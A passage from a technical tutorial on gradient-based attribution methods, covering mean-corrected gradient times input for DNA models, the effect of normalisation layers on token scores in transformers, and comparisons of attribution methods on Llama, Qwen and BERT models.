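The corrected score of the character present is therefore the estimated average fall in the target score if a character drawn at random replaced it. At position 1 the estimated changes are −0.3, −0.6, −0.3 and 0, which average −0.3, so the G scores 0.3. Averaging over only the three real alternatives would give −0.4. For DNA the two versions always differ by a factor of 4/3, which doesn't affect the ranking.

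| Position | Letter | Gradient times input | Mean gradient | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | T | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The correction changes the ranking again. Position 2 had by far the highest gradient times input, but most of its 0.9 came from a slope that all four letters share. After the correction, position 3 moves from last to first, and positions 1 and 2 tie. Position 2 also loses its narrow lead in L2 norm, since the corrected norms for positions 1 to 3 are 0.42, 0.37 and 1.17.

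A single score per position doesn't show how the effects of individual substitutions differ. Position 2 scores 0.3 because three substitutions lower the output by similar amounts, while nearly all of position 3's 0.4 comes from the effect of an A. The table of substitutions is therefore the right source for a question about one variant.

The corrected score is also a gradient-times-input score with a different baseline. Replace the row of zeros with a uniform row, in which every entry is $1/A$, and add up the products along the row:

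$$\sum_a G_{l,a}\Big(X_{l,a} - \frac1A\Big) = G_{l,a_l} - \mu_l$$

Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) used a row of background letter frequencies as the baseline, which works similarly. With frequencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T, the scores for GAT are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.46. This baseline averages the estimated effects of the substitutions, weighting each letter by its frequency. The choice between the two baselines depends on which replacements the user wants to consider. Any baseline row that sums to 1 removes the perpendicular part of the gradient.

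### Raw gradient times input can take any value

The off-simplex term from the first section, applied at every position, shows that uncorrected gradient times input is arbitrary. Pick a constant $c_l$ for each position and define

$$\tilde f(X) = f(X) + \sum_l c_l\Big(\sum_a X_{l,a} - 1\Big)$$

Each bracket is zero for a real sequence, so the two models make identical predictions. The derivative of the added term with respect to any entry at position $l$ is $c_l$, so all the gradient entries there shift by $c_l$, and so does the gradient-times-input score. We can therefore choose the constants to produce any map. For example, adding 0.6, −0.9 and 0.8 at the three positions of GAT gives scores of 1, 0 and 1. The middle letter now seems irrelevant, even though the model's predictions on DNA haven't changed. The substitution estimates stay the same, because $c_l$ appears in both gradients and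 cancels. The corrected scores stay the same too.

This freedom is well known in statistical models of sequences. In *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs*, Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021) note that infinitely many sets of coefficients describe the same function, because each position holds exactly one category. Physicists call switching between these sets a gauge transformation. Zamuner and De Los Rios warn that the apparent relevance of each input depends on which set is used, so the analyst has to choose a rule for selecting one before interpreting the coefficients. Their rule is that the coefficients must average zero over the categories.

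*Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019), a paper on models of protein families, describes two common rules. The first measures every amino acid against the one in a reference sequence, which corresponds to the table of substitution estimates. The second makes the values at each position sum to zero, which corresponds to the mean correction. Either table can be calculated from the other. The paper also notes that the widely used Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of a table's entries, depends on which rule is used.

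Subtracting the same constant from all four entries in a row doesn't change the substitution estimates. *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013), which models the DNA sites where transcription factors bind, subtracts the mean over the four bases because that constant leaves the smallest sum of squares. At position 2 of GAT, the squares of the gradient entries add up to 1.58 before this correction and 0.14 after it.

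### Off-simplex gradients in trained networks

The proof shows that a network could have a large perpendicular gradient without any effect on its predictions, but it takes experiments to find out whether ordinary training produces one. Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 random DNA sequences of 200 letters and planted known motifs in them. Sequences in the positive class received three to five motifs from a small set for five proteins, and the others received motifs from a pool that included 100 unrelated ones. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the classes apart, 50 times each from different random starting weights. Two of the networks were shallow and two were deep, and one of each pair used an exponential function instead of ReLU in its first layer.

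They had planted the motifs, so they knew which positions should score highly. They measured how well the maps matched the motifs in three ways, two using gradient times input and one using the whole gradient. The correction consistently improved the match, both for the plain gradient (which they call a saliency map) and for three methods that average gradients over many inputs. This is good evidence that the correction helps people find motifs, but weaker evidence that it makes the maps more faithful, because if a network ignored one of the motifs, a faithful map of it would match poorly.

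They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position. At 0 degrees the gradient lies along the simplex, and at 90 degrees it is perpendicular to it. The angles for GAT are 25, 73 and 19 degrees, so the second position would be an extreme case. In the deep ReLU network trained on the synthetic data, about 5–15 per cent of the positions in each map had angles above 60 degrees, 10–20 per cent above 45 and 20–40 per cent above 30. The figures were similar for networks trained on laboratory measurements of protein binding.

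The paper's case that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex rests on the distribution of angles, which centres on zero. This reading seems generous, because the measured shares of large angles are not far from chance. A random direction in four dimensions is more than 60 degrees from the simplex about 6 per cent of the time, more than 45 degrees 18 per cent of the time, and more than 30 degrees 39 per cent of the time. Training seems to do little to turn the gradient towards the simplex, as one would expect if doing so does not improve the fit to the data. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to more off-simplex gradient, which is consistent with part of it being left over from before training.

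A large angle often has little visible effect. Many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores, where there is little to correct, and even elsewhere the change can be subtle. The biggest corrections came at positions where all four entries had the same sign, as at position 2 of GAT. The paper's example maps for the networks trained on laboratory data somewhat overstate the benefit, because the team picked sequences that had large angles and looked compelling once corrected. They rarely saw a map look worse afterwards, and they recommend always applying the correction. That seems right, since it takes almost no computation and removes only a part of the gradient that doesn't affect the estimate for any substitution. They also say that it is no "magic bullet", because it deals only with what the network does off the simplex.

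### The space between the corners

A network can also behave arbitrarily on the simplex itself, because training constrains it only at the corners. To see what this does to the gradient, add the following term to a model, for one position $l$ and any constant $k$:

$$k\sum_a X_{l,a}\,(1 - X_{l,a})$$

Each entry of a real sequence is 0 or 1, so every product is zero and no prediction changes. The derivative with respect to an entry $x$ is $k(1-2x)$, which is $-k$ at the character present and $+k$ at all the others. Every estimated substitution at that position therefore moves by

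$$k - (-k) = 2k$$

With $k = 0.2$ at position 2 of GAT, the estimates for C, G and T go from −0.4, −0.3 and −0.5 to 0.0, 0.1 and −0.1, and the corrected score of the A drops from 0.3 to zero. ISM gives the same scores as before because the values at both ends of every edge are unchanged. The added term changes only the values between the ends, where it forms a hump along each edge. The hump is only 0.1 high in the middle, but the estimate uses the slope at its foot.

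We can set the three estimates at a position to any values by giving each letter its own constant. The mean correction therefore removes one kind of arbitrariness but leaves another that is, in principle, just as complete. No formula based on the gradient at a single real sequence can remove the second kind, because two models with the same predictions can have entirely different gradients at that sequence.

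The same algebra shows when the estimates would be exact. Zamuner and De Los Rios start from the fact that an entry equal to 0 or 1 equals its own square, cube and so on. Any function of one-hot sequences can therefore be written as a polynomial with no powers, only products of entries from different positions. If a network followed this polynomial for all inputs, not just one-hot ones, its output would change along a straight line as one row moved from one letter to another. The gradient would then predict the effect of every single-letter substitution exactly, even if the model had many interactions between positions. For a real network, the error in an estimate equals the amount by which the output departs from that line.

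Adding the estimates for single substitutions can give the wrong result when several characters change at once. Suppose a model computes $X_{1,\mathrm G}X_{2,\mathrm A}$, which is 1 if a sequence has G at position 1 and A at position 2, and 0 otherwise. For GAT, the estimated change from replacing either the G or the A is −1, which is correct. Adding the two estimates predicts a fall of 2 when both are replaced, but the output only falls from 1 to 0. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) identifies this as a limit of the sampler described above, whose linear approximation cannot account for interactions between pairs of entries.

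Such interactions can account for much of what a network has learned. Zamuner and De Los Rios trained a small network to recognise coarse images of handwritten digits, then classified the images with a shortened version of its polynomial. Keeping only the terms in single entries lowered test accuracy from 91.4 to 72.5 per cent. Adding the products of two entries raised it to 90.8 per cent.

### How close the estimates come to ISM

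In principle, the gradient may be unrelated to the effect of a substitution, so how well the two agree in a trained network has to be measured. For each transcript, Valencia and Hendrix computed the correlation between their RNA networks' ISM scores and several gradient-based approximations, including the first-order estimate. Correlation does not depend on scale, so estimates that were all twice too large would score just as well.

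They had trained some of the networks only to label RNA as coding or non-coding, and others to output the start of the encoded protein as well. The networks trained on both tasks classified better, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911 in the versions built on their new Fourier layer. ISM also showed that these networks responded to damaged start codons and premature stop codons, as they should, while the plain classifiers largely did not. Yet the gradient methods, including the first-order estimate, approximated ISM poorly for the networks trained on both tasks, where even the best method did worse than the worst method did on the plain classifiers.

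When Valencia and Hendrix trained their better network five times, the ISM maps agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.857, compared with 0.526 for the plain classifier. The better network's substitution effects were therefore more reproducible, but its gradient estimated them less accurately. Valencia and Hendrix suggest there may be a trade-off between a model's complexity and the accuracy of gradient approximations, and they advise anyone who uses such estimates in genomics to check them against real substitutions in the same model.

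A user can run ISM on only a sample of sequences to check how well the estimates match, then use the gradient to shortlist variants from a large collection for exact scoring. For the biologist with a single variant, the estimate saves no computation, because the exact answer takes two forward passes, one with the A and one with the G.

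## Scoring the tokens of a language model

A backward pass on a language model normally produces gradients for the embeddings rather than for the one-hot table. Researchers turn each embedding gradient into a token score either by multiplying it by the embedding or by taking its length. The two scores often disagree, partly because of the normalisation layers that rescale vectors throughout a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

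### From the one-hot table to the embeddings

As the first section explained, the chain rule gives the one-hot gradient for token $a$ as $G_{l,a} = \delta_l \cdot w_a$, where $\delta_l$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $l$ and $w_a$ is the token's own embedding. Gradient times input keeps only the entry for the token present, whose embedding is $e_l$. Therefore

$$\sum_a X_{l,a}\,G_{l,a} = \delta_l \cdot e_l = \sum_k e_{l,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{l,k}}$$

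In practice, a program multiplies each embedding $e_l$ by its gradient $\delta_l$, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The sum equals the one-hot score. The estimated effect of replacing the token at position $l$ with $b$ is $\delta_l \cdot (w_b - e_l)$, where $w_b$ is the embedding of $b$.

The embedding version is also as arbitrary as raw gradient times input on DNA. Some models, including GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's embedding to mark its position. Suppose we add a vector $v$ to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector. The sums stay the same, and so do the predictions and $\delta_l$, but every token's score changes by $\delta_l \cdot v$. In the toy example from the first section, b has the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient is (3, 1), so its score is 6. Choosing $v$ = (0, −6) reduces the score to 0.

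The mean correction also removes this freedom for language models, where it amounts to subtracting the vocabulary's mean embedding from $e_l$ before taking the dot product. The corrected score is harder to interpret for text than for DNA, because it compares a token with thousands of others that mostly make no sense in its place, rather than with three realistic alternatives.

### The dot product and the norm

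Many papers skip the multiplication and use the L2 norm of the embedding gradient, $\lVert \delta_l \rVert$. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving an embedding a small distance $\varepsilon$ can raise the target score by at most about $\varepsilon \lVert \delta_l \rVert$, which happens when the move follows the gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), the norm is 3.16, so a move of 0.01 can raise the score by about 0.03. The norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the output. The gradient may also not point towards the embedding of any real token.

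Suppose a and b stand at two positions that happen to have the same embedding gradient, (3, 1):

| Score | a, embedding (0.5, −1) | b, embedding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Summed product (dot product) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Norm of the products | 1.80 | 6 |

The norm ranks the two equally, while the dot product scores b twelve times higher. Liu and colleagues use the third score as their version of "input times gradient". It differs from the one-hot score because taking the norm discards the signs of the products, so positive and negative products cannot cancel.

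The norm is also arbitrary, because it depends on how the embedding coordinates are scaled. If every embedding had a first coordinate ten times larger, and the network divided that coordinate by ten before using it, no prediction would change. The gradient in the example would become (0.3, 1), and its norm would fall to 1.04. The dot products would stay the same, although they do change when all the embeddings shift.

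*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows these differences on a real film review, using a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The token "eastwood" had the highest score under the gradient norm and the lowest under the dot product. A developer could not tell from these two maps whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

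### Normalisation layers can cancel the score

A transformer's normalisation layers keep its vectors at a standard size. LayerNorm, the older kind, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, only divides the coordinates by their root mean square. In both cases, doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero.

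If rescaling an embedding leaves the model's output unchanged, then $f(ke) = f(e)$ for every positive $k$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

$$e \cdot \nabla f(e) = 0$$

The dot product is zero no matter how important the token is. For a ReLU network without biases, the same calculation showed that the scores add up to the output because $f(kX) = k f(X)$, but here the output doesn't grow with $k$.

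For example, let $e$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the output be the first coordinate divided by the length:

$$f(e) = \frac{e_1}{|e|} = 0.6, \qquad \nabla f = \left(\frac{1}{5} - \frac{9}{125},\; -\frac{12}{125}\right) = (0.128,\; -0.096)$$

The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0, even though replacing the token with one whose embedding is (5, 0) would raise the output to 1, and replacing it with one whose embedding is (0, 5) would lower the output to 0. The gradient norm is 0.16, which does indicate that the token matters. The substitution estimates are +0.64 and −0.48, which have the same signs as the true changes of +0.4 and −0.6.

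BERT adds three vectors for each token (one for the word, one for its position and one for its text segment) and passes the sum directly to a LayerNorm. Apart from the effect of the LayerNorm's $\epsilon$, rescaling the sum at any position doesn't change the model's output, so the dot product of each token's summed embedding with its gradient is zero. A map made from these dot products would contain only rounding errors and the effect of $\epsilon$.

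The one-hot score uses only the word vector and is generally not zero. The scores of the word, position and segment vectors must sum to zero, so the word's score is the negative of the other two combined. Suppose (3, 4) is the sum of a word vector (1, 3) and a position vector (2, 1). The word scores 0.128 − 0.288 = −0.16, and the position scores +0.16. The word's score is a rough estimate of how adding the word to the position vector alone changes the output. Removing the word would leave (2, 1) and raise the output from 0.6 to 0.89, so the score has the right sign but is about half the correct size. In code, "embedding" could mean either the word vector or the summed vector, and using the summed vector gives a blank map.

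Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out how much gets through when $\epsilon$ is included. They multiply gradient by activation on both sides of a LayerNorm and compare the totals. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the layer divides out, the total on the input side is the total on the output side multiplied by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \sigma^2}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 is left.

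Most recent models put the normalisation inside each block. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, write the first step of such a model as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

The attention layer receives a normalised copy of the vector, and a residual connection carries the original around it. Doubling $x$ doubles the original but doesn't change the attention output, so their sum changes direction and the model's output usually changes too. This is why the dot product isn't exactly zero in these models. But it still doesn't capture what the first attention layer does with the token, because that layer's output doesn't depend on the vector's scale.

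We can add such a block to the example. It reads the normalised copy of (3, 4), adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the first coordinate, and returns (4.2, 4), which has length 5.8. After a final normalisation the output is 4.2 / 5.8 = 0.72, and the token's score is about −0.10. The score is negative, even though this is the only token, because the block's input is normalised. The block therefore still adds 1.2 when the embedding shrinks, and the output rises towards 1. In a deep network, the outputs of many blocks may outweigh the original embedding. Rescaling the embedding would then change the output very little, and the scores would add up to almost zero.

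### Early tests on BERT-sized models

Bastings and colleagues built a test in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They enlarged two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity by 20 per cent, adding examples whose labels depended on artificial tokens. In the simplest version, a single token decided the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

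BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order, were trained on the altered data and got at least 99.7 per cent right on test sets where every text contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, and a faithful map should rank them first. Passing this test is much stronger evidence that a map is faithful than agreement with human readers, although a single decisive token is easier to identify than evidence spread over a whole review.

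Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. That method appears to be the gradient norm, the simplest of those compared. BERT's normalisation layer may explain the result, because it ties each word's dot product to the position vector but doesn't force the norm towards zero. They also found that details such as the choice of logits or probabilities can greatly affect a method's performance, so a result for "gradient times input" applies only to the version tested.

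*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about gradients in general. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, gradient-based methods did best of the groups compared across three tasks and three model architectures. The criteria included faithfulness, consistency across similar data and how well the scores reflected the model's confidence. The study also measured plausibility by comparing the maps with passages that human annotators had marked. It ran each gradient method with a mean and with an L2 norm over the embedding coordinates. The choice made little difference to saliency, but in one comparison it changed the result for gradient times input from 0.502 to 0.394.

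The two studies fit together if gradients contain useful information about which tokens matter and the step from gradient to score sometimes loses it.

### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

Ali and colleagues try to repair gradient times input. They start from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output back through the network and divide it up at each layer so that the total stays the same. Gradient times input can be seen as a simple member of this family, so they checked each part of a transformer to see where the total changes. They found that it changes in normalisation and attention, and that normalisation is the worse of the two.

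An attention head combines information from different positions. For each position $j$ it computes

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$$

The weights $p_{ij}$ add up to 1 and depend on how well the query at position $j$ matches the key at position $i$. A token can therefore affect $y_j$ both through its content, $x_i$, and through the weights. Gradient times input includes both effects. Ali and colleagues show that, as a result, the total score of the inputs $x_i$ differs from the total score of the outputs $y_j$ by a term that depends on how the match between query and key varies with the content.

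Their remedy treats the attention weights and the normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass. In code, this takes a few calls to `detach`, which stops gradients from flowing through a value. The program then runs ordinary gradient times input, at least as fast as before. In the first example, holding the factor 1/5 fixed makes the output $0.2\,e_1$. The gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the whole output. In the example with a residual connection, fixing both factors gives a score of 0.72, compared with −0.10 from the ordinary gradient.

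Ali and colleagues tested the method on text, images and molecules by adding or removing the features that each map ranked as relevant, and it beat the existing methods on most tasks. However, each transformer block also contains a small ordinary network, the MLP, whose nonlinear activation functions can keep the scores from adding up to the model's output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations used special rules for attention but not for the MLP. The paper's own rule passes a unit's score through the activation function unchanged, which is the same as fixing the ratio of the function's output to its input. If every nonlinear part is fixed in this way, the model becomes linear for that one input, and the scores add up to the output apart from any biases.

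Scores can add up to the output and still miss a token's influence. Suppose an attention head reads two earlier tokens with contents 10 and 0, and a third token supplies the query. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the head returns 9. With the weights held fixed, the first token scores 9 and the other two score 0, even though a different query could reverse the weights and reduce the result to 1. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives the query side a score of zero, so a token whose only role is to direct attention elsewhere does not show up in the map.

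Fixed normalisation also hides an effect. Raising the second coordinate of (3, 4) to 5 would lower the output from 0.6 to 0.51 by making the vector longer, but the modified gradient for that coordinate is 0.

AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) keeps some of the missing effect. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes AttnLRP's efficient form as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass with altered rules at the activation, attention and normalisation layers. Jantsch and colleagues explain that AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion to approximate the softmax that produces the attention weights. This lets queries and keys receive scores, but the totals no longer match exactly.

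### Tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral

Jantsch and colleagues start with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and propagate it back through a linearised copy of the network. Each input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position, so this too is gradient times input with a modified gradient. The method gives half the weight to the content path and a quarter each to queries and keys, instead of holding the attention weights fixed.

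They compared it with older methods by replacing token embeddings with zero vectors. In one test, they zeroed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. In the other, they zeroed all the other tokens and measured how much of that probability remained. The total below is the second measure minus the first, so higher is better. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all three tasks, which were completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb).

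| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input clearly beats chance on SQuAD, where the answer sits in one short span, but not on the other tasks. Jantsch and colleagues also report results for Llama-2-7B, two Qwen models and a Mistral model. Gradient times input beats the random ranking by more than two points in only three of the eleven combinations of the five models with the tasks. The results come from a single run without error bars, so small gaps mean little. The new method usually comes first, but the mean attention weight beats it on film reviews with Llama-2, for example.

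They also measured how far the sum of each method's scores differed from the target logit on 200 factual statements, and the results support the normalisation argument. The normalised gap was 1.01 for gradient times input and 0.73 for target propagation. If the gap is a fraction of the logit, as its name suggests, scores that add up to zero would give a gap of exactly 1.

They also varied the weights on the attention paths, which shows how much the score drops when attention is held fixed. On IMDb, the balanced setting scored 38.26. Using only the content path, as holding the attention weights fixed does, lowered the score to 28.37, and using only queries and keys lowered it to 6.78. The best score, 40.10, came from moving most of the query-and-key share to the queries, which get zero under Ali and colleagues' rule. The balanced score is higher than the 30.17 in the main comparison, although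 the model, task and setting appear to be the same, so only scores within this experiment can be safely compared.

### Targets other than one logit

All these maps explain a single token's logit. In open-ended text, many continuations may be acceptable, so choosing one as the target is somewhat arbitrary. With a contrastive target, the map explains the choice between two tokens. Liu and colleagues instead explain the whole prediction.

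Let $y$ be the model's final vector for the next position, after the last normalisation. The model multiplies it by a matrix $U$ to get the logits for the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues choose a direction $v$, differentiate the single number $v \cdot y$ while holding $v$ constant, and take the norm of the gradient at each input token. One backward pass is enough for any choice of $v$, and they propose three:

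- Semantic Scope uses the row of $U$ for a chosen token, so it is the ordinary gradient norm for that token's logit.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, so the target is the length of $y$. A longer $y$ with the same direction makes all the logits more extreme and the prediction more confident.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the predicted probabilities most.

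Fisher Scope needs a further step, because a direct measure of change in the prediction has no useful gradient. The usual measure, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, is zero when nothing has changed and can only rise from there, so its slope at that point is zero. Its curvature is not zero, and Liu and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities $p$:

$$F = U^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)U$$

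The required direction is the leading eigenvector of $F$. It accounts for only about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity on average, but adding up to 255 more directions barely improved the results.

Fisher Scope also avoids a weakness of logits described earlier. Adding the same vector to every row of $U$ shifts all the logits equally without changing the probabilities. This changes the Semantic Scope map but not $F$. Temperature Scope's target, the length of $y$, is odder, because the final normalisation would make it constant if the layer didn't also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. It is therefore harder to say what Temperature Scope measures in ordinary text.

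Liu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with between one and four billion parameters, on two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story, which readers can guess only from the wider context. The other dataset consists of German talks translated into English. In 1,000 passages from each dataset, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. For Llama-3.2 3B on LAMBADA, the average fall was 0.23 for random tokens, 0.69 for integrated gradients, 1.12 for their unsigned version of input times gradient, 1.16 for Semantic Scope and 1.17 for each of the other two methods.

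The best Scope method significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.16. The choice of target therefore matters less here than the difference between any of these methods and chance. Still, surprisingly, methods with no information about the correct token were slightly better at finding the tokens it depends on than methods that used it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on.

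In this test, gradient times input does far better than chance, whereas in Jantsch and colleagues' test it mostly doesn't. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues take the norm of the products, so positive and negative products can't cancel. In the example with $e$ = (3, 4), the products are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 but have a norm of 0.54. Jantsch and colleagues compare the sum of their scores with the logit, which makes sense only for signed scores. The models and tasks also differ, so the signs may not explain the whole difference. Without the signs, multiplying by the embedding seems to make little difference. The unsigned product beats the plain gradient norm in six of Liu and colleagues' twelve combinations and loses in the other six.

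How tokens are blanked also affects the comparison. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, all the gradient methods gave almost identical results on Gemma-3 1B. With zero vectors, the fall on LAMBADA had been 0.69 for integrated gradients and 1.67 for Fisher Scope.

### From word pieces to words

A tokeniser may split "unhappily" into "un", "happi" and "ly", but a reader usually wants one score for the word. With signed scores, the natural choice is to add the pieces' scores, because the first-order estimate for changing several embeddings together is the sum of the separate estimates. If the pieces score −0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the word scores −0.3. Averaging would give −0.1 and would make long words look less important just because the tokeniser had split them.

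A word whose pieces score −0.9 and 0.9 gets a sum of 0, although each piece may matter a great deal, so looking at the pieces is useful before dismissing the word. The sum also leaves out interactions between the pieces, which are probably common, since "un" means little without what follows.

Norms need a different rule. If three pieces have gradient norms of 3, 4 and 0, the norm for all their coordinates together is

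$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 0^2} = 5$$

This extends Liu and colleagues' interpretation to the whole word, whose score is then the largest response to a small joint movement of all its pieces. Adding the norms gives 7 and favours words with many pieces, while taking the largest norm gives 4 and ignores the other pieces. Papers should state which rule they used, because the choice can change the ranking of words even when the token scores are identical.

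### From one generated token to a whole response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and each step has its own prediction to explain. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities at each step. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this product to score prompt tokens without gradients. The logarithm turns it into a sum:

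$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If the target at each step is the log-probability of the token produced, adding the signed scores over all steps gives exactly the map for the whole response's log-probability, which a single backward pass can compute. Adding scores for logits doesn't give this map, because the sum of the chosen tokens' logits isn't a log-probability. Adding gradient norms doesn't give it either. If a prompt token's gradient is (3, 1) at one step and (−3, −1) at the next, its effects on the response's log-probability cancel, but the norms sum to about 6.3.

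Shilpika and colleagues' own score for a prompt token is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt. The denominator is the average of the response's probabilities with each vocabulary token in that position, weighted by how likely the model finds each token there. This average is more sensible than the mean correction's because implausible tokens count for little, but computing it requires the response's probability under every alternative.

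Summing over steps also misses some of the prompt's indirect influence. Walker and Ewetz (2025) note in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that existing methods score only the prompt tokens at each step and discard the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. This matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The answer may depend almost entirely on the last line of reasoning, which depends on the prompt, so the prompt's direct scores for the answer can be tiny.

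Their solution is to score every earlier token at each step, including the generated ones, and then pass the credit back. They replace negative scores with zero and divide each step's scores by their total. Suppose the first generated token gets 0.8 of its score from prompt token A and 0.2 from prompt token B. The second gets 0.1 from A, 0.1 from B and 0.8 from the first generated token. Directly, A and B look equally important to the second token. Passing back the 0.8 gives A a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 and B a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. If $M$ is the table of normalised scores, with a row and a column for every token, the same calculation for all tokens at once is

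$$M(I - M)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz tested this with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using tasks that need several steps of retrieval or reasoning. Faithfulness improved by up to 40 per cent on average. They describe the graph as a structured abstraction, and it assumes that influence passes along in fixed proportions. It also discards negative scores, which are evidence against a token, because they would make the totals unstable when passed back. The graph can therefore show which parts of the prompt an answer came from, but not which parts made it less likely.

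## Saturation and interactions between characters

Even an exact derivative can give a wrong account of what produced an output. Two toy models show how. Each has two features, with a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent, and we look at an input that has both. In the OR model, either feature is enough:

$$f = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are 0, and gradient times input accounts for none of the output. In the AND model, both features are needed:

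$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The output is again 1, but now each feature has a gradient of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output.

| | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one feature | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of each feature when both are present | 0 | 1 |

In DNA, the OR model describes a protein that binds any sequence with at least one GATA site. If a sequence has two sites, a gradient map gives both zero attribution. The AND model describes a pair of proteins that bind only where GATA and CAGATG occur together, and each motif then receives an attribution equal to the whole output. Words in a film review can interact in the same ways. "Awful" and "dreadful" behave like OR because either word makes the review negative. "Not" and "bad" behave like AND because they express praise only in combination.

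*Explaining Explanations* (2020) found both patterns in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training it on film reviews. Each negative adjective mattered less when more of them described the same noun. DistilBERT had also learned that "not" reverses a negative adjective, which a simpler convolutional network did not fully capture. DistilBERT classified 91 per cent of the validation reviews correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the simpler network.

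The gradients in the table do correctly predict what happens when one feature disappears: the OR output stays at 1 and the AND output falls by 1. They go wrong only when a reader treats them as shares of the output. What separates the models is the interaction between the features, which we can measure as

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is −1 for OR, where the features duplicate each other, and +1 for AND. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, point out that no method with one score per feature can represent such interactions. *Explaining Explanations* therefore scores pairs of features. In "painfully funny", for example, "painfully" has a negative score of its own but a large positive interaction with "funny". The drawback is the number of pairs, since a 200-letter sequence has 19,900 pairs of positions.

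### Flat regions, pooling and kinks

A ReLU unit that is switched off has a slope of exactly zero. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a paper on genetics, describes vanishing gradients as a common problem for gradient-based interpretation and ties them to the choice of activation function. The OR model can be built from one such unit:

$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 1 - h$$

When both features are present, $h$ is off and no gradient passes through it, even though the output is 1 because $h$ is off. Sigmoid and tanh units inside a network cause the same problem at both ends of their range, as does the sigmoid at the output.

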